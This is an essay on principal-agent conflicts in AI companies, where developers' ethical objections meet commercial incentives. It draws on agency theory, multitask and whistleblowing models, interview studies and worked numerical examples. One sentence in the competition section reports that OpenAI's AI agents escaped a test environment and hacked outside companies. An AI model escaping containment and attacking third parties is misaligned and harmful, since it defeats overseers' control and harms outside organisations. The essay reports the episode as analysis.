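# Principal-agent problems inside AI companies: when developers' ethical judgement conflicts with employers' commercial incentives

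## Who is the principal and who is the agent in an AI company?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, hires another, the agent, to do work on its behalf, and the agent has different aims and knows or does things the principal cannot fully observe. Since the 1970s economists have used the idea to study shareholders and managers, landlords and sharecroppers, and insurers and their customers. It also helps to describe the conflict inside artificial intelligence (AI) companies when some developers (engineers, researchers, and safety and policy staff) come to believe that the work their employer wants would harm other people. On the simplest reading, the employer is the principal and the developer is the agent. Legal scholars also apply the framework to AI agents, meaning software that acts for its users, as Kolt does in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), but in a dispute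 between a company and its staff the agents are people.

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, describe a typical case in which a company is building a tool to guide hiring decisions. Late in the work, its developers notice that the tool discriminates against minorities and that removing the discrimination may lower its performance. When they tell management, managers may dismiss the concern or even threaten to replace the developers.

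The case is a composite that Strümke and her co-authors based on developers who had approached them at conferences, many of whom asked whether they should risk their jobs over such things. It illustrates a kind of conflict but doesn't show how common that conflict is. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) describes a real counterpart, a CV-screening system built by Amazon that systematically disadvantaged women. Amazon found the bias in testing and scrapped the tool, so a commercial employer in this position does not always go ahead with the product.

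### The economists' model

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform some service and delegates some decision-making authority to the agent. The delegation matters because a company that hires a machine-learning engineer cannot spell out every choice of training data or every test worth running. It pays for the engineer's judgement, and an engineer with other aims will sometimes use that judgement in ways the company would not have chosen.

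Jensen and Meckling call the resulting expense agency cost and divide it into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and steering the agent through direct observation, budgets, pay policies and operating rules. Bonding costs are what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct. The residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best. In an AI company, launch reviews are a form of monitoring. If an engineer quietly spends three weeks on a fairness fix that management would have refused to fund, the value of the work left undone is part of the residual loss.

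These costs come from two kinds of ignorance on the principal's part, which Arrow (1984) named hidden action and hidden information in *The Economics of Agency*. Under hidden action, which insurers call moral hazard, the principal cannot see what the agent does and cannot infer it from the result, because luck also affects the result. Under hidden information, the agent has learned something the principal has not, so the principal cannot tell whether the agent's action was right even after seeing it. In the case of the hiring tool, how hard the developers looked for bias is a hidden action, and what they found is hidden information until they report it.

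Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) models hidden action mathematically. The agent chooses an effort *a*, which together with a random factor θ determines an outcome *x*(*a*, θ). The principal sees only *x*, so the agent's pay must be a function *s*(*x*) of the outcome. The agent's satisfaction is *U*(*s*(*x*)) − *V*(*a*), where *U* is the value of the pay and *V* is the burden of the effort, which increases with *a*. The principal looks for the pay rule that leaves it best off, subject to two constraints: the agent must expect enough satisfaction to take the job, and the effort must be the one the agent would choose unwatched under that rule.

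Because of that last constraint, the principal can't simply give a cautious agent the steady wage they would like. A steady wage gives no reason to work hard, so the principal has to tie pay to results, which exposes the agent to luck. Holmstrom gives the example of a repairman whose effort determines how long, on average, a machine runs before it breaks. If the owner could see the effort, they would agree on a flat fee and an effort of 1. When the owner sees only the running time, the best contract pays more the longer the machine runs, but effort still falls to ½ and combined welfare drops from 3/4 to 9/16. Holmstrom also proved that, within the model, any further information about the agent's action, even if imperfect, can make both parties better off.

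### Where the model fits badly

In Holmstrom's model, the conflict comes entirely from *V*, the agent's dislike of effort. *Ethical AI Systems and Shared Accountability* (Yoo and Giannetti, 2024) applies the same assumption to AI ethics. Its principal is the end user of an AI system, and its agent is the system's developer, who can put high or low effort into making the system behave ethically and prefers low effort at any given reward. Users who want more ethical systems must therefore pay developers more.

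The developers of the hiring tool have the opposite preference. They want to do more ethical work than their employer cares to fund, and the drawback for them is that the work displeases the employer. A bonus for ethical effort would help with Yoo and Giannetti's problem but do very little for the developers' problem.

Agency theory still covers this case. Jensen (1994) argued in *Self-Interest, Altruism, Incentives, & Agency Theory* that altruism does not make anyone a perfect agent, meaning someone who decides purely by another person's preferences. His example was Mother Teresa, who would have refused to devote her energy to whatever ends an employer chose, because she wanted to help the poor of Calcutta. A developer who worries about rejected job applicants is an imperfect agent of the company for a similar reason.

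The way to score the outcome does change. Jensen and Meckling measure the residual loss from the principal's side, so an agent's departure from the principal's interest always counts as a loss. If the departure spares job applicants from discrimination, their sum leaves out the applicants' gain because the applicants are not party to the contract. Arrow saw a related gap in the agency models of his day, which dealt mostly with money. They did not capture professional responsibility, which he observed rests largely on ethics that people absorb in training, backed by formal punishments and reputation. *What's Wrong With Agency Theory?* (Pepper, 2019) also disputes the premise that money is agents' only motive.

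The standard principal-agent problem also fits the hiring tool case poorly in another way, which may be more important. It depends on concealment, but developers who object openly have disclosed the hidden information, and everyone can see if they refuse to continue. Holmstrom notes that a principal who can observe the agent's action can use a "forcing contract", which penalises the behaviour the principal does not want. A threat to replace the developers works in much the same way. If they give in, the principal-agent problem in the economists' sense is over, but the tool still discriminates. Quiet resistance, such as working slowly or adding a fix without approval, is much closer to the textbook case.

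### Society as the third party

Strümke and her colleagues use a model with three parties because a two-party model cannot account for that remaining harm. In their model, society's interest is ethical AI development, and the company's interest is profit and survival in its market. The developer's first interest is keeping the job. Ethical development comes second, and developers want it because they are members of society too.

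From this, Strümke and her colleagues derive what they call a social dilemma, in which society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but individuals hold back because they would lose too much by doing so. The best-known example is the tragedy of the commons, in which people with free access to a shared resource use it up. Strümke and her colleagues say the developer's position does not match this example. The developers in the hiring case are not overusing a resource but would have to risk their livelihoods to prevent a harm that falls mainly on strangers.

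They add that the situation is "reminiscent of the so-called principal-agent problem", with employers as principals and developers as agents, but they do not take the comparison further. They are right to be cautious, because a principal-agent problem arises when the agent departs from the principal's wishes, whereas the harm in this social dilemma arises when the agent complies. Developers who keep quiet and ship the hiring tool are following their employer's instructions, and doing so harms the applicants.

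The ranking of interests is an assumption, however. Strümke and colleagues did not survey developers to find out how many put their jobs first, and the answer surely varies with savings, visas and the job market. "Society's interest" is also hard to define. The researchers hold that everyone with a stake in a system should agree on what counts as ethical, but they concede that no mechanism exists for reaching such an agreement. Developers therefore end up as "judge and jury" without training for the role. An employer can hold a different, defensible view of what society needs. It might argue, for instance, that a flawed hiring tool is still less biased than the recruiters it would replace.

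Strümke and colleagues see companies as facing a dilemma similar to that of their developers. A company that slows down alone to do careful ethical work may lose ground to competitors that do not, though they acknowledge that such work is sometimes a commercial advantage. They would resolve both dilemmas at the developers' level, by making AI development a licensed profession.

### The company as the public's agent

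The framework can also treat the company itself as the agent. As early as 1984, Arrow suggested that in pollution control, society may be regarded as the principal and the polluter as an agent whose actions it cannot fully monitor. Cofone and Strandburg apply the same idea to firms that design or use algorithms to make decisions about employment, housing, education and credit. These firms control choices that affect people's rights, and outsiders see the decisions but not the compromises behind them. Anti-discrimination and consumer protection laws give the firms duties to the public, which makes them the public's agents "for certain purposes". Cofone and Strandburg argue that even a firm with no ill intent has a predictable reason to choose a biased method that saves it money, and to say little about it, when applicants bear the errors.

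The hiring tool involves two agency relations. The developer is the company's agent, and the company is the public's agent as far as discrimination law applies. If the developers describe the tool's defects to a regulator or refuse to finish it, their employer sees agents who have put their own preferences ahead of the job, while the public gets monitoring it could hardly get elsewhere. A report to management, however, can serve both principals, since the company learns of a legal danger before a rejected applicant sues.

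Employees of AI companies have claimed this monitoring role for themselves. In June 2024 thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about their systems' risks and have only weak obligations to share it. Without effective government oversight, they argued, staff past and present belong to the small group able to hold the companies "accountable to the public". The signatories have an obvious stake in that conclusion, but evidence from elsewhere supports them on who does the reporting. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that in at least 90% of its cases the whistleblower, the person who reported the wrongdoing, was an employee of the organisation responsible. (The study looked only at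 cases in which somebody did report, so it cannot tell us how often employees know and stay silent.)

Holmstrom's result about imperfect information helps explain why a principal might value such reports even when some are mistaken. But the principal in his model can act on what it learns by changing the agent's pay, and the public's nearest equivalent is the law. The legal duty is clear for a discriminatory hiring tool, whereas the 2024 signatories complained that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Where no law imposes a duty, calling the company the public's agent is only a moral claim, and an employer may reasonably reply that it never agreed to that role. Cofone and Strandburg describe the proper scope of such duties as contentious and leave the question open.

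### Several claimants to one developer's loyalty

Within the company, it is not obvious whom the developer serves. Jensen and Meckling argued that a firm is a legal fiction that serves as a meeting point for contracts among individuals, and that it is a mistake to treat it as a person with intentions. They wrote that agency problems exist "at every level of management". The product manager who orders the developers to ship is also somebody's agent, and may be pursuing a launch bonus that does not benefit the shareholders. In the usual account, the chain ends with the shareholders, whose agents are the directors. Pepper rejects that account and denies that shareholders own the firm.

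Some AI companies have further complicated the question of who the principal is by writing a mission into their founding documents. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form lets directors weigh stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. A developer at such a company can argue that objecting to a decision is loyal to the employer's declared aims, and that a manager who overrules the objection is departing from them. The strength of that argument depends on the mission's wording, which companies can change. Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI removed all the safety language from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company. Investors may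 also press companies to put profit ahead of the mission. Before Anthropic's stock-market listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty to balance profit against mission could lead some investors to discount the shares.

A profession could be another principal. Doctors answer to a medical code as well as to the hospital that pays them. AI developers have no broadly accepted code of that kind, so for now a developer who appeals to professional duty is appealing mostly to conscience.

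Shareholders, mission, profession and public can all claim the developer's loyalty, but none of them usually decides whether the developer still has a job next month. Under at-will employment, the default rule in California under Labor Code § 2922 (2024), either side may end a job that has no fixed term simply by giving notice. The rule does not shield an employer from claims of discrimination or retaliation (punishing an employee for raising a concern), as the California Chamber of Commerce reminds its readers in *May I fire someone based on at-will status?*

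## How do commercial goals push ethical work aside?

A company can end up doing very little ethical work without forbidding it or dismissing anyone for it. Suppose the managers behind the hiring tool sincerely want it to be fair, but promote the people who ship features on time. A developer with a full week then has to take the hours for bias testing from the work that leads to promotion. An economic model of how people divide their effort between such duties predicts that developers will neglect the testing unless the company limits how strongly it rewards shipping features.

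### Two tasks in one working week

In Holmstrom's 1979 model, the repairman had one job and the question was how hard he would work at it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave the agent several jobs. It starts from an argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the exams covered. Both could be right, because pay by results affects what people work on as well as how hard they work.

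In the simplest version of the model, the agent spends *t*₁ hours on one task and *t*₂ hours on another. The personal cost of the work, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), depends only on the total hours, so both tasks are equally tiring. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a reward of α₁ for each hour's worth of results on the first task and α₂ on the second. The agent adds hours to a task until the reward for one more hour equals its cost, *C*′. The agent therefore spends time on both tasks only if α₁ = *C*′(*t*₁ + *t*₂) = α₂. If one task pays even slightly more per hour, the agent spends all their time on it.

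Suppose nobody can measure results on the second task. The employer then can't reward them, so α₂ is zero, and the only way to get both tasks done is to set α₁ to zero as well and pay a flat wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's care and courtesy. If the job is worthless without the care, the best contract contains no incentive pay, even for a contractor who does not mind financial risk.

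A flat wage can work in this model because Holmstrom and Milgrom drop the assumption that people dislike all work. Up to some number of hours, the agent is content to work, has no preference between tasks, and will follow the employer's wishes.

In an invented example, a developer is content to work 40 hours a week. Beyond that, work becomes steadily more tiresome, and the pay needed to make an extra hour worthwhile rises from nothing at 40 hours to $100 at 50. The company wants 30 hours of feature work and 10 hours of testing for harm, and on a flat salary it gets exactly that. It then introduces a bonus of $100 for each hour of feature work but offers nothing for testing, because it can't tell a week of good testing from a week of bad. The developer now works 50 hours, since the bonus is too small to justify working longer, and spends all 50 on features.

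A second developer in the same job cares about the people the product might harm. For this developer, the peace of mind from testing is worth $125 an hour at the start of the week, and that value falls steadily to zero by the tenth hour of testing. With the $100 bonus in place, the developer tests for two hours, until another hour is worth only $100, and then switches to features.

| Bonus per hour of feature work | Indifferent developer: hours on features / testing | Concerned developer: hours on features / testing |
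|---|---|---|
| None | 30 / 10 | 30 / 10 |
| $50 | 45 / 0 | 39 / 6 |
| $100 | 50 / 0 | 48 / 2 |

A developer's concern makes a difference, but a large enough bonus overrides it, and at $125 the concerned developer stops testing too. Anyone who kept testing for all ten hours under the $100 bonus would give up $1,000 a week.

Whether the bonus is a mistake for the company depends on who would have suffered the harm. Suppose an hour of feature work is worth $100 to the company. The bonus gets 20 more hours of it from the indifferent developer, worth $2,000, but the company has to add $500 to total pay to make up for the extra fatigue. That leaves it $1,500 better off before counting the lost testing. If that testing would have saved the company $3,000 in lawsuits and repairs, the bonus loses it money, and it should go back to a flat salary. But the bonus is profitable if the testing would have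 saved the company only $1,200, even if it would also have saved the public $5,000. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for flat pay depends on the unmeasured task being very important to the employer. It may not be when the harm falls on people outside the company, and better measurement alone would not change that.

Holmstrom and Milgrom say that their model best suits piece rates and commissions, and few developers are paid either way. Promotions, performance reviews and share grants create similar incentives less mechanically, and a good manager can credit work that no metric captures. But developers still have an incentive to favour features over testing as long as those rewards depend more on features.

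Another remedy in their model, besides flat pay, is to divide the work between people. One employee gets strong incentives for the tasks that are easy to measure, and another gets weak incentives for the rest. A separate AI ethics team is one such arrangement. The tasks must be separable for this to work, but an ethics team that finds bias in a model usually needs the product team to retrain it.

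### Workers who believe in the mission

Many people join AI companies because they believe in the company's stated mission. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model workers like these, with doctors, teachers and researchers as their examples. A project's chance of success equals the worker's effort *e*, which costs the worker *e*²/2. If the project succeeds, the worker gets a bonus *b* and satisfaction θ from serving the mission. The worker's best choice is *e* = *b* + θ, so satisfaction replaces bonus one for one.

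The employer gains π from success. If the worker has poor prospects elsewhere and π is larger than θ, the employer's best bonus is (π − θ)/2. With π = 0.6 and θ = 0.2, the bonus is 0.2 and the chance of success is 0.4. For a worker who cares only about money (θ = 0), the bonus rises to 0.3 and the chance of success falls to 0.3. The employer therefore gets more work for a smaller bonus from a worker who believes in the work.

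The employer loses this advantage if it changes the mission after hiring, which Besley and Ghatak call "mission drift". If the change leaves the worker with no satisfaction at all, the chance of success under the old bonus drops from 0.4 to 0.2. Raising the bonus to 0.3 brings the chance back only to 0.3, and the employer's expected return, after the bonus but before the basic wage, still falls from 0.16 to 0.09. To make up the loss, the new mission would have to raise π from 0.6 to 0.8. The employer therefore has a commercial reason to keep a mission that staff believe in, until the profit from dropping it gets large enough.

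Besley and Ghatak apply this to charities whose donors give money on condition that the mission changes. The donor gets the change, but the staff become less motivated and less productive. Investors who press an AI company to put profit first are in much the same position. Besley and Ghatak expect the damage to fade as an organisation recruits people who like the new mission. This helps the company's output, but in the earlier example the company would be replacing the developer who still did two hours of testing with one who did none.

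Besley and Ghatak's model leaves out the case that matters most here, a developer who has come to think a product harmful and may actively want it to fail. In the model, θ, the non-monetary benefit a worker gets from a project's success, never falls below zero. A disillusioned worker is therefore at worst indifferent to whether the project succeeds, like someone who works purely for the money.

### What ethics workers described, 2019–2022

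The closest look at how ethical work lost out from day to day inside technology companies comes from interview studies that predate the current generation of AI models. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations in late 2019, most of them in the United States, whose jobs touched on responsible AI and directly affected products. Eleven of the 26 did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and some had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews. Interviewees most often said that their employers measured them on work that brought in revenue. A majority said one of their biggest difficulties was the lack of any adequate metric for responsible AI.

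This is close to the multitask model, except that some interviewees thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than missing ones. Staff in product teams had to express their work in terms of clicks, new users or the rate at which customers left, and those numbers could fail to measure what the work was meant to achieve.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and observed about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Their interviewees met little open hostility, and colleagues said they were happy to help, but one former employee of a large company recalled "just this pressure to get this thing out." Product managers controlled the time and the budget, and leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. Teams often consulted the ethics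 staff only after they had trained a model, when any serious change would delay the launch.

Numbers worked against the ethics staff even when they tried to supply them. An intern at a company that lived on user engagement had the task of showing that it would lose more money by not slowing the spread of harmful material than by slowing it. In his time there, he never saw evidence concrete enough to meet that standard, and without it the default was to go on raising engagement. Engineers who were given fairness tools asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often no law or research finding could tell them. (It was a reasonable question. A team can't plan its work around a target that nobody will define.)

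Ali and colleagues also found that frequent reorganisations pushed ethical work aside, a cause that the multitask model doesn't include. Ethics workers kept losing the contacts they relied on, and the intern had three bosses in three months. These workers usually had no authority to stop a launch, so they depended on persuasion, and after each reorganisation they had to start again with people they didn't know.

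Giving ethics work to separate teams did not solve the problem either. When Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about ethics teams, six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company. This sample of acquaintances is too small to generalize from, but the answers fit the interviewees' accounts of working at a distance from the product. Some companies have done the opposite. According to *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), Microsoft defended laying off one of its AI ethics teams by saying that it had broken up the central group and moved individual workers into product teams. Ethics staff are then closer to the decisions, but their work again has to compete with product launches.

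Sometimes ethical work is never weighed against commercial goals because nobody recognises it as ethical. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene on ethical grounds but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making.

In other cases managers understood the problem well. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) collected 115 survey responses from software engineers between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. They did not limit the study to AI or to large companies, and they let the engineers decide what counted as an ethical concern. One engineer objected to an app that tracked employees' locations on their own phones, and proposed switching the tracking off whenever employees left the work site. The manager agreed about the privacy problem but turned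 down the fix because it was too much work. The company judged that protecting employees' privacy was worth less than a few days of programming, so difficulty in measuring ethical work does not explain its decision.

Widder and colleagues sorted the concerns by how much of the business they called into question: a bug, a feature, a whole product, or the company's reason for existing. The narrower ones were easier to resolve. An engineer who reported an error in safety simulations for construction cranes got an immediate investigation, because several recent accidents had made everyone nervous. An engineer at a payday lender thought complaining was pointless, since the only remedy would have been to close the company. One would expect this pattern from the numerical example, with ethical work surviving where it also saves the employer money.

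A few of Widder and colleagues' respondents secretly did their work badly or left it unfinished, which Besley and Ghatak's model rules out. One, whose employer wanted a way round spam filters, deliberately built it badly. Another only pretended to finish the task. Their managers faced a textbook principal-agent problem, with hidden action and a worse product.

Employers' reasons appear in these studies only second-hand or in passing. Ali and colleagues spoke to one director at a large company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said that small teams could not audit every product, and that each product team had its own standards, launch reviews and launch metrics. His point about auditing is a strong one for any company with thousands of features. He also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced there, which is harder to believe because academics had repeatedly criticised his part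 of the company for racially biased algorithms.

None of the three studies shows how common these problems are. Rakova and colleagues found some of their interviewees through referrals from earlier ones. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. Widder and colleagues recruited engineers who already had concerns, and warn that their results do not show how widespread a given concern is. The studies also found exceptions. A few of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees worked where responsible AI was a recognised and paid part of the job, and a small minority of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described compulsory impact assessments at the start of development.

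### Newer surveys

More recent evidence covers more people but in less depth. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reported on a paper by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, who used a 2024 survey of 421 software developers. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security feature for watching citizens.

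The regret suggests that ethical doubts extend well beyond the volunteers and specialists in the older interviews. The 74% is harder to interpret. Some of those developers may have been thinking of their salaries, but others may believe that a security feature of this kind can be justified, as would an employer who asked for one. The question was also hypothetical, so it measures what developers expect they would do.

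LeadDev's *Ethics are being forgotten as the AI race heats up* (2025) reports that 45% of respondents to the publication's own survey named ethical issues as a problem for engineering organisations. Engineers still worried about bias, as in the earlier studies, but now also about whether AI companies had taken training data without consent, and about the electricity and water that data centres use. Many of them now worked at companies that bought AI models from others, where acting on an objection to the training data means giving up the tool altogether. John Cranney, vice-president of engineering at the training company Secure Code Warrior, said that commercial teams could not refuse a model over possibly tainted data because "competitive pressures are too strong".

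Eren Celebi is an engineer at the advertising firm WPP. A healthcare client wanted an AI application to help nutritionists recommend what babies should eat. Celebi's team thought this was too risky for a system that can't guarantee correct answers, and persuaded the client to take a research tool for the nutritionists instead. The objection succeeded because the team could offer something else the client was willing to buy.

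These newer sources are consistent with the older interviews but don't test the multitask model, since neither source records how developers divide their time or what their employers reward. Cranney's remark points to pressure from an employer's rivals, which Holmstrom and Milgrom's model leaves out.

### Why a company hesitates to slow down alone

The economist Andrei Shleifer argued in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) that people often blame greed for conduct that competition explains better. In one of his examples, firms that cut costs by using child labour can lower their prices. A rival owner who finds child labour repugnant then earns less and has less money to spend on acting ethically, without having become any greedier. Shleifer thought competition might have the opposite effect in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and people with more money are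 willing to pay more for ethical conduct.

Game theorists call the short-run version a prisoner's dilemma. In a simple example, two AI companies can each take their time over safety or rush. Each earns 3 if both take their time and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Whatever its rival does, a company earns one more by rushing, so both rush and earn 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had taken their time.

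Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the leading AI companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma in July 2026, after more than 1,200 of their employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition for an international way to slow AI development. The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said pacing the work was probably "in everyone's interest".

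The arguments against slowing down are serious. Axios put the share of the US stock market tied to expectations about AI at roughly 40%. Companies and policymakers in the United States also feared that Chinese developers would take the lead if American ones held back. A company that believes its rivals are less careful can argue that slowing down alone would make the world less safe, because those rivals would then build the most advanced systems. Every company in the race can make this argument about the others, which also makes it a convenient one.

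The dilemma is probably less strict than the payoffs above imply. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, and Altman said the episode had forced it to pause its model training. So a company can stop for a while without waiting for its rivals, at least when the danger is obvious and the company itself is embarrassed. The payoffs also depend on the harm from rushing falling mostly on other people. Executives who thought that rushing might ruin their own company would have a reason to go slowly whatever their rivals did.

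Competition affects individual developers through the rewards in the multitask model. When leaders fear falling behind rivals, they bring launch dates forward and give more credit for meeting them, so the concerned developer spends two hours on testing instead of six. A manager who wanted to return to flat pay and ten hours of testing would have to explain to investors why the product was late.

### When safety helps a company sell

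Commercial goals can also support ethical work. Cork Protection, a cybersecurity firm, told LeadDev that it used Google's Gemini models because their privacy protections made it confident that its data would stay private and not be used for training. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees justified their work by arguing that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than repairing the damage afterwards. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

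Ethics workers learned to make their case in business terms. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. A machine-learning researcher in Widder and colleagues' study was uneasy about a system that would identify people from their faces. He told his managers that the team was too small for that task, and they agreed to switch to an easier one, checking whether two pictures showed the same person.

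Besley and Ghatak's model suggests another commercial reason for restraint. If a company's engineers believe in its mission, they work harder for smaller bonuses, so a reputation for caution can recover its cost through recruitment even before customers notice it. Besley and Ghatak meant the model mainly for charities, schools and public agencies, but they say the same reasoning could apply to a profit-making firm such as The Body Shop, a cosmetics retailer that opposed animal testing.

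All this reduces the conflict between profit and ethics but doesn't remove it. Safety sells best when the buyer would be harmed without it and can check for it. Cork Protection, for example, was protecting its own data and could read Google's terms. An employer buying a hiring tool may care about discrimination lawsuits but doesn't suffer the discrimination. The applicants whom the tool wrongly rejects didn't choose it, and most will never learn that it was why they were rejected.

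## Does it matter that a developer who objects can be replaced?

A manager who threatens to replace the developers of the hiring tool is claiming that they will lose their jobs if they object, and that objecting will achieve nothing because somebody else will finish the tool. Either claim can be true without the other. A developer with an equally good offer from another company loses little by objecting, even if the project continues without them. The only engineer who understands the system might be able to stop the project but still lose a fortune in shares.

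### When dismissal is a threat

Losing a job hurts only to the extent that the job was better than the next one. The difference, counting pay, shares and anything else the employee values, is the job rent. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) uses this idea to explain why unemployment persists. In its model, employers cannot observe effort without cost, so workers can slack off. Autor's (2003) lecture notes on the model begin with a labour market where everyone has work at the going wage. A firm there can fire a slacker, but another firm will immediately hire the same person on the same terms, so dismissal is no penalty.

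Employers can make dismissal a penalty by paying more than the going wage, which economists call an efficiency wage. Suppose slacking is worth *e* to a worker, the employer catches slackers with probability *p*, and the job is worth *R* more to the worker than the next best option (the job rent). The worker will keep working hard if *p* × *R* is at least *e*. If slacking is worth $1,000 and the chance of getting caught is 5%, the rent has to be at least $20,000. When every firm raises pay for this reason, labour becomes more expensive and firms hire fewer people. Since all the firms then pay the same high wage, dismissal hurts workers by leaving them unemployed. But a fired worker who quickly finds a worse job also loses something, and that is probably closer to the position of most AI developers.

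When developers earn more than they could elsewhere, the fear of losing that extra pay discourages them from objecting to a product as well as from slacking. It may discourage open objection more, because the employer doesn't have to detect it. A company that pays generously to attract and motivate good people therefore gives them a reason to keep quiet, whether or not any manager wants that.

### A condition for speaking up

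An invented condition makes the trade-off easier to see. By the developer's own values, speaking up is worthwhile if

*q* × *H* > *d* × *R* + *k*

Here *q* is the chance that the objection changes the decision, and *H* is the value the developer places on avoiding the harm. The costs of objecting depend on *d*, the added chance of dismissal, *R*, the job rent, and *k*, which covers other costs such as legal advice or a stalled promotion.

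A developer might have a job rent of $1.5 million, mostly in shares. If speaking up adds 20 percentage points to the chance of dismissal, the expected loss of rent is $300,000. Other costs add $50,000. If the objection has a 2% chance of success, *H* must exceed $350,000 / 0.02, or $17.5 million.

| Change from the starting case | *q* | *d* | *H* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.2 | $17.5 million |
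| Half the added risk of dismissal | 0.02 | 0.1 | $10 million |
| No added risk of dismissal | 0.02 | 0 | $2.5 million |
| Five times the chance of success | 0.1 | 0.2 | $3.5 million |

*H* measures how much avoiding the damage matters to this developer, in the same units as the developer's own money, rather than the size of the damage. Someone who counts a dollar of harm to strangers as ten cents of their own would need to foresee $175 million of damage before speaking up in the starting case. For a developer who would find it unbearable to have kept quiet, *k* is negative. If it is below −$300,000, the developer speaks up even with no hope of success.

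Comparing the second and fourth rows overstates the effect of *q* relative to *d*, because *q* rises fivefold while *d* only halves. Doubling *q* would lower the threshold to $8.75 million, slightly below the result of halving *d*, because the $50,000 of other costs doesn't shrink when dismissal becomes less likely. If managers almost never listen, even a developer with complete job security has to value preventing the harm at $2.5 million for objecting to be worthwhile.

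Replaceability raises *d*, because a company can dismiss people more freely when others can do their work. It lowers *q* only if the objection relies on withholding labour. If the developers instead persuade their manager that the hiring tool will lead to a lawsuit, the manager has a reason to fix it no matter who writes the code.

### The employer's calculation

An employer facing a refusal has to compare the cost of delay with the cost of hiring. Suppose each week's delay to the hiring tool costs the company $100,000, and the objector's fix for its bias would take four weeks. Keeping the objector and making the fix would cost $400,000. Hiring a replacement from outside the company would cost $750,000, made up of $150,000 for recruitment and $600,000 for the six weeks lost while the new person learns the system, so the company should keep the objector and make the fix.

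The answer changes if a colleague on the same team can take over within a week. Dismissing the objector then costs $250,000, made up of $100,000 in delay and $150,000 to fill the vacancy later. The replacement who matters most may therefore be a colleague, and a shortage of engineers elsewhere gives the objector little protection. Moving the objector to another project would cost only $100,000, since it leaves no vacancy. A company that dismisses them instead must have some other reason, such as expecting the same person to object again, no longer trusting them with confidential plans, or wanting to discourage others. If fixing the bias would save $350,000 in legal costs, the net cost of the fix is only $50,000, which makes it the company's cheapest option.

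There is also a good argument for not letting any one employee stop a project. If a project needs 20 people, each of whom has an independent 5% chance of objecting on grounds of conscience, the chance that nobody objects is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A company in which every objection was final would abandon nearly two-thirds of such projects, though 19 out of 20 employees, on average, saw nothing wrong with them. Replacing an objector can protect the judgement of the majority as well as the launch date. (Colleagues' silence is weaker evidence of agreement, however, if each of them also has $1.5 million to lose.)

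### If somebody else will do it

One argument that refusing is useless is that the work stops only if everyone who could do it refuses. If *n* people could each do the work alone, and each refuses independently with probability *s*, the work goes ahead with probability 1 − *sⁿ*. With five candidates who each have an even chance of refusing, that is about 97%.

A single refusal makes the difference only when all the others refuse too, which happens with probability *s*ⁿ⁻¹.

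| Chance that each person refuses | People who could do the work | Chance the work goes ahead | Chance that one person's refusal decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 97% | 6% |
| 50% | 20 | Over 99.9% | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 90% | 5 | 41% | 66% |
| 90% | 20 | 88% | 14% |

If a developer can influence the outcome only by refusing, the last column gives *q* in the condition for speaking up. Refusing looks hopeless when few others would do the same and fairly effective when most would. This is why Strümke and colleagues would start with developers. If no company could find any willing to do unethical work, the companies' own dilemma would disappear too. They expect a shared professional code to make it very unlikely that another developer would step in. By the formula, if there were 20 possible replacements, the code would have to make each refuse with a probability of about 99.5% to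 bring the chance of the work going ahead down to 10%.

Both of the formula's assumptions can be wrong, though. Work on a large AI system usually takes several people. If a task needs three of the five candidates, and each still has an even chance of refusing, the task goes ahead only half the time. Refusals are also unlikely to be independent. Colleagues see the same test results and talk to one another, so if one person refuses, others may be more likely to refuse too.

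### Experiments on the replacement excuse

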